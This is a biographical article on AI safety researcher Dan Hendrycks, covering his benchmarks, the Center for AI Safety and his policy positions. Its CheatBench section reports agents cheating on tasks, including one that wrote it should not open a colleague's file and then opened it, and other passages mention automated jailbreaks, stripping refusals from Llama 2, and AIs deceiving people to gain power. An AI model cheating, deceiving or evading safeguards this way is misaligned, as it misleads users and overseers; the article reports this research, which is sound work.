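# Dan Hendrycks: a professional biography

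## Education and student research at Chicago and Berkeley

Dan Hendrycks (born 1994 or 1995) is an American machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the risks of artificial intelligence, supports other researchers and campaigns on the subject. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hendrycks has advised AI companies and become prominent for speaking publicly about the technology's dangers, but he first became known for technical work. As a student, he helped create a formula used in many well-known AI models, methods for detecting inputs that a model is unlikely to handle correctly, and tests that developers relied on for years to compare their systems.

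- 2016: publishes the GELU activation function and a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, both with Kevin Gimpel
- 2018: BS, University of Chicago
- 2018–2019: Outlier Exposure and ImageNet-C, on how models cope with unfamiliar data
- 2020–2021: the MMLU and MATH tests, then a research agenda for the field
- 2022: PhD in computer science, University of California, Berkeley; co-founds CAIS

Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt advised Hendrycks at Berkeley. On his university homepage, he lists research support from the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship and the AI Fellowship of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the effective altruism movement.

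### How he came to AI safety

An earlier version of Wikipedia's *Dan Hendrycks*, relying on a 2023 Boston Globe profile, reports that Hendrycks credits the 80,000 Hours programme for his focus on AI safety but denies being an advocate of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit from the effective altruism movement that advises people on choosing careers that benefit others. Effective altruists try to work out where money and working hours do the most good, and many of them rank the risks of advanced AI among the most important problems. Hendrycks has also named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about machines that surpass human intelligence, as an influence.

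The forum post *Dan Hendrycks and EA* questioned the denial because the movement had influenced Hendrycks since his first year at university, he had gone through the 80,000 Hours programme, and his organisation had taken money from two of the movement's funders. A commenter replied that he too had accepted such money and attended the conferences without being "an EA", and that Hendrycks was most likely just being honest. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Nobody in the exchange disputes the influence or the funding, but neither obliges a person to adopt the label.

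Hendrycks's concern with safety goes back to his undergraduate years. In a paper published in October 2016, he gave AI safety as a reason for wanting to know when a model is wrong.

### The GELU activation function

His most widely used contribution was an activation function, which had no particular connection with safety. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function, a simple formula that determines what goes on to the next layer. The formula can't be a straight line, because a hundred layers would then be equivalent to a single linear formula and could compute nothing more than one layer can.

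For years the usual activation function in neural networks was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a smoother alternative in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. Gimpel worked at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. According to a footnote, Hendrycks was also there when he did the work, although the paper's byline now lists his affiliation as Berkeley.

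They started from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any of them. Ordinary dropout ignores the size of a unit's input. Hendrycks and Gimpel made the odds depend on it: keep the input x with probability Φ(x), and otherwise replace it with zero. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at or below x. A finished network should give the same answer each time, so they took the average of the two outcomes:

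Φ(x) · x + (1 − Φ(x)) · 0 = x · Φ(x)

That product is the GELU. At x = 1, Φ(x) is about 0.84, so the GELU returns 0.84 where ReLU returns 1. At x = −1, Φ(x) is about 0.16, so the GELU returns −0.16 where ReLU returns 0. Further from zero the two are nearly equal. At x = 3, the GELU returns 2.996 and ReLU returns 3. They differ mainly around zero, where ReLU has a sharp corner and the GELU has a gentle curve that lets small negative values through. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a paper on programs that learn to play Atari games, credits this with steadier gradients for negative inputs. Training procedures use gradients to determine which way to adjust each weight, and ReLU's gradients are zero wherever its input is negative.

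The first results were favourable but modest. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared the GELU with ReLU and the ELU on images, speech and text. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error rate was 20.74% with the GELU, 21.77% with ReLU and 22.98% with the ELU. On labelling the parts of speech in tweets, it was 12.57% with the GELU and 12.67% with ReLU. These figures are medians of three to five runs on networks that are tiny by later standards.

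The GELU became important because other people used it in their models. *Hadamax Encoding* lists BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and OpenAI's GPT series as the most notable examples, and Hendrycks's homepage adds Vision Transformers, a family of image models. Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks*, a biographical note from a foundation that has funded him, goes further and calls the GELU the default in "nearly all" leading models. That description is now out of date. Meta's Llama models, for instance, use a gated unit built on a similar function, x multiplied by a sigmoid curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested that function in their GELU paper and found it usually better than ReLU but worse than the GELU.

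### Errors, outliers and corrupted images

Most of his other student research concerned robustness, or how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. An input of a kind that the training data did not contain is called out-of-distribution. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, has no category for such an input, so a classifier of handwritten digits will still label a photograph of a dog as a digit.

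A classifier will often assign a high probability to its prediction even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that converts the network's final scores into probabilities that sum to one. Because softmax uses exponentials, a small lead in the scores becomes a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average top probability of 91%. The noise contained no digits, so the figure is worthless as a measure of confidence if taken at face value.

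They observed that the figure is still useful for comparison, because real digits tended to score even higher. So they proposed a method that needs no new training. It runs the classifier as usual and flags the input for a human or a fallback system if the highest class probability falls below a threshold. The same check catches ordinary mistakes, since wrong answers also tend to have lower top probabilities than right ones.

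To avoid depending on one choice of threshold, they measured how often a randomly chosen normal input scored above a randomly chosen abnormal one. Guessing would give 50%. For a classifier of small photographs, the figure was 95% when the abnormal inputs were unfamiliar scenes and 93% when they were images the classifier had labeled incorrectly. The method did much worse when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. For a grammar tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, the figure for detecting words from blogs was only 61%.

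Hendrycks and Gimpel called the method a baseline and said they hoped others would beat it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to surpass, but Hendrycks co-wrote the survey. An unrelated group quickly built on the method, which is better evidence of its influence. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which widens the gap in top probabilities between familiar and unfamiliar images. In the paper's headline comparison, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

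The ODIN paper also considered training the classifier on examples of outliers, but rejected the idea because no training set could cover the endless possibilities. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tried this approach in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They took a trained classifier and continued its training on two kinds of data at once. It kept learning to label normal images correctly, while also learning to spread its probability evenly over all the classes for images from a large and varied outside collection. They weighted the second goal in the training objective so that accuracy on normal images hardly fell.

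The method had to work on outliers that the classifier had not been trained on, so they kept the outside collection separate from the outliers in the test. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set the detector to catch 95% of the outliers and counted false alarms on normal images. The false alarm rate fell from 34.9% with the 2016 baseline to 9.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, it fell from 66.3% to 14.0%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, which was still high. A classifier of house numbers that had seen only natural photographs as outliers learned to flag emojis. Artificial outliers made by adding noise to images did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern and failed to detect other outliers. These results answered the ODIN paper's objection by showing that a training set need not cover every outlier if it is real and diverse enough.

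Besides detecting strange inputs, a model has to work on degraded ones. A self-driving car, for example, still has to recognize the road in snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested how well image classifiers perform on degraded images. They introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. It was named after ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that the field then used to measure its progress.

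ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow, frost and fog) and digital damage (such as pixelation and heavy compression). Each type has five levels of severity, making 75 corruptions in all. Researchers are supposed to train on clean images and use the corrupted ones only for testing, because a network's results on a corruption it was trained on are little evidence of how it would handle a new one.

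A model's score, the mean corruption error (mCE), is the average of 15 ratios, one for each type of corruption. Each ratio is the sum of the model's error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 network that serves as the reference. This division keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

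However, a model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts the model's error rate on clean pictures to measure only how much the corruption raises it.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
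| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The second row shows the main finding. ResNet-50, a much better classifier than AlexNet, made fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures but lost slightly more accuracy to the corruption. Years of progress had raised accuracy but barely improved robustness itself, and Hendrycks and Dietterich called the supposedly superhuman classifiers of the day "decidedly subhuman". However, the lower rows show that newer designs did better on the relative measure too, and that the larger ResNeXt beat the smaller one, so robustness could improve. The project had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology.

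### MMLU and MATH

His next benchmarks tested language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. By 2020 such models were matching people on new language tests within about a year of the tests' publication, though they plainly knew less than people do. In response, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much broader exam, known as MMLU. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25% on average.

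The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored at about that level. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), reached 43.9% after seeing up to five sample questions. UnifiedQA, a far smaller model specially trained to answer questions, scored 48.9%. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and its confidence in a subject could be 24 points away from its accuracy. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. The 89.8% figure for human experts is partly an educated guess, which Hendrycks and colleagues made for subjects where they lacked the 95th percentile score of real exam-takers.

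MATH, which appeared the following year, looked even harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, graded their difficulty from 1 to 5 and included a worked solution for each. A model has to produce the final answer itself, and a program checks it for an exact match. The first models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A few university students also tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

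In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same slow rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that bigger models alone would not be enough and that the field would probably need new algorithms. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Progress came far sooner than that arithmetic suggested. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, passed 50% on MATH. It also relied on extra training on mathematical text, step-by-step solutions, and choosing the most common answer from many attempts at each problem, so the forecast was right that size alone would not be enough.

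Both benchmarks now leave little room to distinguish between current models. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model scored 92.3% on MMLU and 94.8% on MATH. Researchers have since moved to harder problems. *MathNet* (2026), for example, collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of the problems in its test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 69.3%. In *Community Perspective*, a Schmidt Sciences interview, Hendrycks recalled that AI systems once "could barely do arithmetic" but had reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2024, and he warned that their risks could change just as quickly.

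### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

By 2021 Hendrycks was thinking about the direction of the whole field; TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, a 2023 profile, mentions that in the same year he forecast Elon Musk's return to AI development. That September he published a research agenda with his adviser Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the work into four areas:

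- robustness, or withstanding attacks and rare events
- monitoring, which covers detecting misuse, judging how far to trust a model's outputs and finding hidden functions in it
- alignment, or building models that pursue human values even where those are hard to specify
- systemic safety, or reducing dangers in a model's surroundings, for instance by using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks

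His own papers fit under the first two headings, but according to the agenda they had settled little. Five years after the experiment with random noise and the digit classifier, detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise unfamiliar noise as abnormal. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted robustness research to look beyond tiny, invisible changes to an image, which were the standard form of attack in the literature at the time. For example, someone disguising malicious software does not need to make it resemble a harmless program, as long as the detector misses it.

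The case for starting safety work early rests largely on examples from other branches of engineering. A report for the US Department of Defense had estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The designers of the internet gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Starting early also leaves more time to find errors that experts miss. A flawed proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs, stood for years after peer review. Companies under pressure also cut corners. Hendrycks and colleagues cited the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in haste to keep up with a competitor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

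These are analogies, and in the same paper Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on older engineering practice, because a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of learned weights that nobody can read or patch line by line. A lesson about timing can still hold even where the techniques do not transfer, but the 75% figure comes from systems unlike neural networks and is little evidence of how early safety work on them needs to start. The argument about competition depends less on the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that regulators tend to act only after a disaster, and could demand more of companies if researchers had workable safety methods ready beforehand. The agenda therefore included building a community of such researchers, and in 2022, after finishing his doctorate, Hendrycks co-founded CAIS.

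## Founding and directing the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang, who became its managing director. Its stated purpose is to reduce "societal-scale" risks from AI. It does research and advocacy, and helps other people do safety research. Its early projects were aimed mainly at researchers and included a workshop and several prize competitions at academic conferences in 2022. Its advocacy became widely known in 2023 through a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

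CAIS has had a large influence for its size. TIME put its staff at "more than a dozen" in September 2023. In June 2025, CAIS announced that it had appointed Josué Estrada as chief operating officer.

Much of CAIS's early money came from funders close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.16 million for general support in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to the movement, paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that the lawyers recovering money for FTX's creditors had asked a court to let them subpoena CAIS about the payments, because CAIS had declined to account for them voluntarily. A bankruptcy estate can pursue gifts like these even if the recipient did nothing wrong.

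### Computing and teaching for other researchers

Safety research often requires large models that academics may not be able to afford to run. CAIS gives them free computing time. Its cluster has 256 A100s, a type of Nvidia chip used to train and run AI models, and a team that helps people use them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. Companies train their leading models on far more chips, but 256 are enough to study and modify existing models.

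Several well-known papers relied on the cluster. In one, researchers found a way to automatically generate text that bypassed the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems. Another group spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2, after which it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A third paper found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. The cluster has also supported research by Hendrycks and his staff, not only by outsiders. By September 2025, CAIS had narrowed access and was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

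Hendrycks wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2024 textbook for newcomers that is free to read online. Its eight chapters assume no technical background. They explain how current AI systems work and how they could cause a catastrophe, then discuss what to do about it using ideas from safety engineering, the study of complex systems, ethics and game theory. CAIS runs an online course based on the book, and its website advertises the course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". That figure can be at most a count of students, and is little evidence of what they did afterwards.

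CAIS has also offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks and $2,000 scholarships for students who find a mentor in the field, according to its *CAIS Field Building*.

### The rule on general capabilities

Unusually, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does not pursue research that improves safety "as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities", according to its *CAIS AI Safety Research*. General capabilities are a model's overall competence across tasks. A more competent model is safer in that it makes fewer mistakes, but it can also be more dangerous if misused, and AI companies are already working on competence for commercial reasons. The rule is meant to direct CAIS towards improvements that would not happen anyway.

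The relative score in Hendrycks's ImageNet-C benchmark follows similar logic. A clearer example from his time as director is the WMDP benchmark, published in March 2024. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions test knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The same paper introduced a method for making a model "unlearn" such knowledge while keeping its other abilities, which makes the model safer without making it more capable.

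Many cases are less clear, and *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper Hendrycks co-wrote, proposed a way to test them. Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on standard tests into a single capabilities score, and checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score across many models. Many followed it closely, so a company could report progress on "safety" just by training a more capable model. The test can show that a benchmark fails to separate safety from capabilities, but not whether a given project will speed up AI development, which is the harder part of applying the rule.

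### Representation engineering

In October 2023 Hendrycks and 20 co-authors, led by Andy Zou, published *Representation Engineering*, which describes a method for reading and changing a language model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another as it processes text. Developers usually make models safer in a different way, by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

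The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for example by telling the model to answer honestly in one and dishonestly in the other. They record the activations for both and look for a consistent direction in which they differ. They can then use that direction to monitor the model, since activations that lie far along it suggest that the model is in its "honest" state. They can also add it to the activations while the model is running, which pushes the answers towards honesty without retraining the model.

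One version of the method raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 54.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The intervention added no new facts to the model, so the model must have had better answers available than it was giving.

TruthfulQA is a doubtful measure of honesty, though, because a model can also fail it through ignorance. MASK (2025), a later benchmark from CAIS and Scale AI, tries to separate dishonesty from ignorance by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, while representation engineering improved honesty. This finding supports the method better than the TruthfulQA result does, although Hendrycks co-wrote both the MASK and representation engineering papers.

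In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, Hendrycks described using the method to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers usually train a model to resist many known jailbreaks. He would instead find the internal patterns that correspond to harmful content and install "circuit breakers" that stop the model whenever those patterns appear. In principle, this would also work on jailbreaks nobody has seen before. CAIS lists a July 2024 paper on the technique.

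### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 MMLU had become too easy for the best models. That September CAIS and Scale AI, a data company that Hendrycks also advised, invited experts to submit questions that current models could not answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the resulting exam, and Hendrycks was one of the paper's three senior authors. The exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, with topics ranging from category theory to the tail anatomy of hummingbirds. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

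Each question needed a short, unambiguous answer that a quick web search would not turn up. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine them, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. The organisers kept some questions private to detect models that had been trained on the public ones. They paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

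OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and its o1 model scored 8.0%. The highest initial score was 13.4%, from o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. These scores exaggerate how far behind the models were, because the organisers had picked questions that such models got wrong. The models' stated confidence is more revealing, because it exceeded their accuracy by a typical gap, or calibration error, of between 73 and 89 percentage points.

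Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam* by the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, now lists a top score of 61.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A perfect score may not be possible, because some of the official answers are probably wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers reviewed a sample and put the figure at about 18%.

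It is hard to say whether Humanity's Last Exam follows CAIS's rule. CAIS labels it a "Capability Benchmark", and critics of such tests argue that developers improve what they can measure. Companies quoted MMLU scores for years when they launched new models, and many now quote scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam also gives these companies a large collection of problems that leading models had failed, along with the answers. MMLU raises the same worry, although Hendrycks published it two years before CAIS existed.

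In the exam's defence, the rule excludes only research that improves safety by making models more capable, which a test does not do. Phan and colleagues also argue that scientists and policymakers need a common measure of progress to discuss risks and regulation sensibly. CAIS also uses the exam directly for safety. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, overconfidence on the exam's questions is one of six measures in the Risk Index, which CAIS uses to rank leading models.

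Some capability tests are clearly safety work. Hendrycks told Schmidt Sciences that, for one project, virology students at Harvard and MIT photographed their lab work and asked an AI what to do next, to find out whether it could guide an amateur through handling a virus. Humanity's Last Exam does much less to test for such dangers, since its organisers banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

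The exam therefore follows the letter of the rule but fits poorly with its aim of helping safety more than capabilities. Its accuracy scores are at least as useful to developers as to regulators. No one knows how much harm that does, because it is hard to tell how much a popular benchmark speeds up AI progress. The defence of MMLU and its successor depends on the value of informing the public, which is more a reason to make an exception to the rule than a way of satisfying it.

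### CheatBench

There is less doubt about CheatBench, a benchmark of dishonest behaviour in AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the work the user wanted. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments with planted opportunities to cheat. Hendrycks is the last of its 13 authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

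In one task, the agent competes against other players to work out where a photograph was taken, using only visual clues. The image's metadata refers to a file that contains the coordinates. Trying to open the file counts as cheating, but noticing the reference does not. In another task, the agent has to design a protein so that a manager can assess its ability, and a leftover log includes the location of a colleague's designs. After seven of its designs were rejected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next command.

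The overall score is the average of the scores in ten categories. In most categories, the score is the percentage of runs in which the agent tried to cheat. For sycophancy, it is how far the agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's views or interests. The table gives results for six of the nine agents tested.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Protein design | Software engineering | Overall |
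|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 70% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 95% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

An agent's record in one kind of work poorly predicts its behaviour in another. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had by far the lowest overall score, usually cheated when asked to prove an open conjecture. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it, and agents that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty did not cheat any less.

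On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer models from the same companies. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to act on the ones they found. Greater capability did not eliminate cheating, but the low score of Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a capable model need not cheat often.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as cheating, because most of the assignments do not explicitly forbid the shortcut. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer doesn't have to list every prohibited act either, and that an explicit ban would alert the agent to the test. But their own chess experiment shows how much the wording matters. Another researcher's earlier prompt had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which might reasonably suggest that they could use one. When Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate their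 chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Some of the remaining cases may also be misunderstandings, but that is an unlikely explanation for the one in which Claude Opus 5 wrote down why it should not open the file.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Excluding sycophancy, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. A low score does not guarantee honesty, since it shows only that the agent did not take these particular opportunities to cheat.

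Gray Swan AI, a security company that Hendrycks co-founded, published results from a separate test in December 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The Gemini model cheated often in both tests. The OpenAI figure is harder to compare because CheatBench tested an earlier version of the model on different tasks.

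### Honours

TIME included Hendrycks in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, in September 2023. Its profile covered his leadership of CAIS, the extinction statement and his new role as safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. The same year, Schmidt Sciences awarded him an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship for his work on breaking AI systems down into smaller components that people can understand and control. This work became representation engineering.

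Vox also named him to its Future Perfect 50 for 2024, a list of people working to make the future better, and Forbes chose him for the AI category of its 30 Under 30 list for 2025.

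## Public positions: from the 2023 extinction statement to a call for a pause

Hendrycks has argued since 2021 that competition leads AI developers to neglect safety, and he came to believe that the result could be human extinction. While his view of the problem has changed little, the solutions he proposes have become much more drastic.

| Date | What he supported | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
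| May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Not specified |
| 2024 | Safety plans and audits for the most expensive models | California |
| March 2025 | Deterring rival states through the threat of sabotage | National governments |
| November 2026 | An indefinite pause on the largest training runs | Politicians in Washington |

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published a 22-word statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The heads of the three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

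According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Many researchers had worried in private without knowing how many colleagues agreed. The statement gives no probability of extinction, no date and no account of how it might happen, and it proposes no policy. Hendrycks told the New York Times that a long menu of measures would have diluted the message. A short sentence suited the statement's purpose, but it also let company leaders sign without promising to do anything differently.

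Hendrycks explained his reasoning in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies and armies will hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because those that refuse will lose to those that don't. He also argued that this competition will favor systems that promote their own spread, possibly by deceiving people and gaining power, even if nobody intends that outcome. The argument depends on competition staying fierce and on people failing to select for safer systems, and governments could change both.

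Critics mainly objected that the statement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased automated decisions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for the risks in the statement to materialise and that talk of them was a distraction. On the day the statement was published, Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

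Later evidence favours Hendrycks on public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat worried more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. The experiments could not test whether legislators and funders, whose time and money are more limited, can also attend to both. Narayanan's point about capability now looks weaker, because by mid-2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a famous 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

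### California's SB 1047

In 2024, Hendrycks went from issuing a general warning to supporting a specific bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February, and the CAIS Action Fund was one of the three sponsors that formally backed the bill and campaigned for it. The Action Fund is a separate advocacy arm because American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do.

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for companies that modified such a model. In its final form, it required their developers to:

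- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a redacted copy
- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down the copies they controlled
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage
- take reasonable care to prevent such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours

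It also protected whistleblowers and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

The case for the bill followed from Hendrycks's view of competition. If a careful company falls behind a careless one, voluntary promises are hard to keep, but a legal standard binds both. He had made this argument for safety regulation in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside.

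OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on national security belonged with the federal government. Others feared that the threat of liability might stop companies from publishing the weights of open models, because a developer can't control what people do with copies anyone can download. Wiener amended the bill to answer some of these complaints, for example by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Critics also attacked Hendrycks over his stake in Gray Swan AI, a company that might have profited from the new rules.

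The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He wrote that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom's point soon gained some support. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones, and put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. The bill would not have covered V3. But this is a reason to improve the threshold more than a reason to have no law, since the veto left expensive models unregulated too. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require outside audits.

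### *Superintelligence Strategy*

By March 2025 Hendrycks had turned from companies to states. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper's central claim is that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter the attempt. The argument has four premises:

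1. A state that controlled a superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Its rivals would therefore be in grave danger whether the project succeeded or failed.
2. The danger could arrive quickly. Once AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement, a small lead could become impossible to close. Rivals could not afford to wait and see.
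3. Rivals have the means to intervene. They could spy on a project, corrupt its training runs, hack the power supply of its data centres or, in the last resort, bomb them. Large data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend.
4. Each government knows all this about the others. It therefore expects a bid for dominance to fail, and has little reason to make one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also proposed that governments keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and make more chips at home so that their economies and armies do not depend on Taiwan.

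The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to know how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold made this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph buildings, but a decisive advance might be an idea that requires no new chips or buildings. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or bomb a data centre because of a false alarm.

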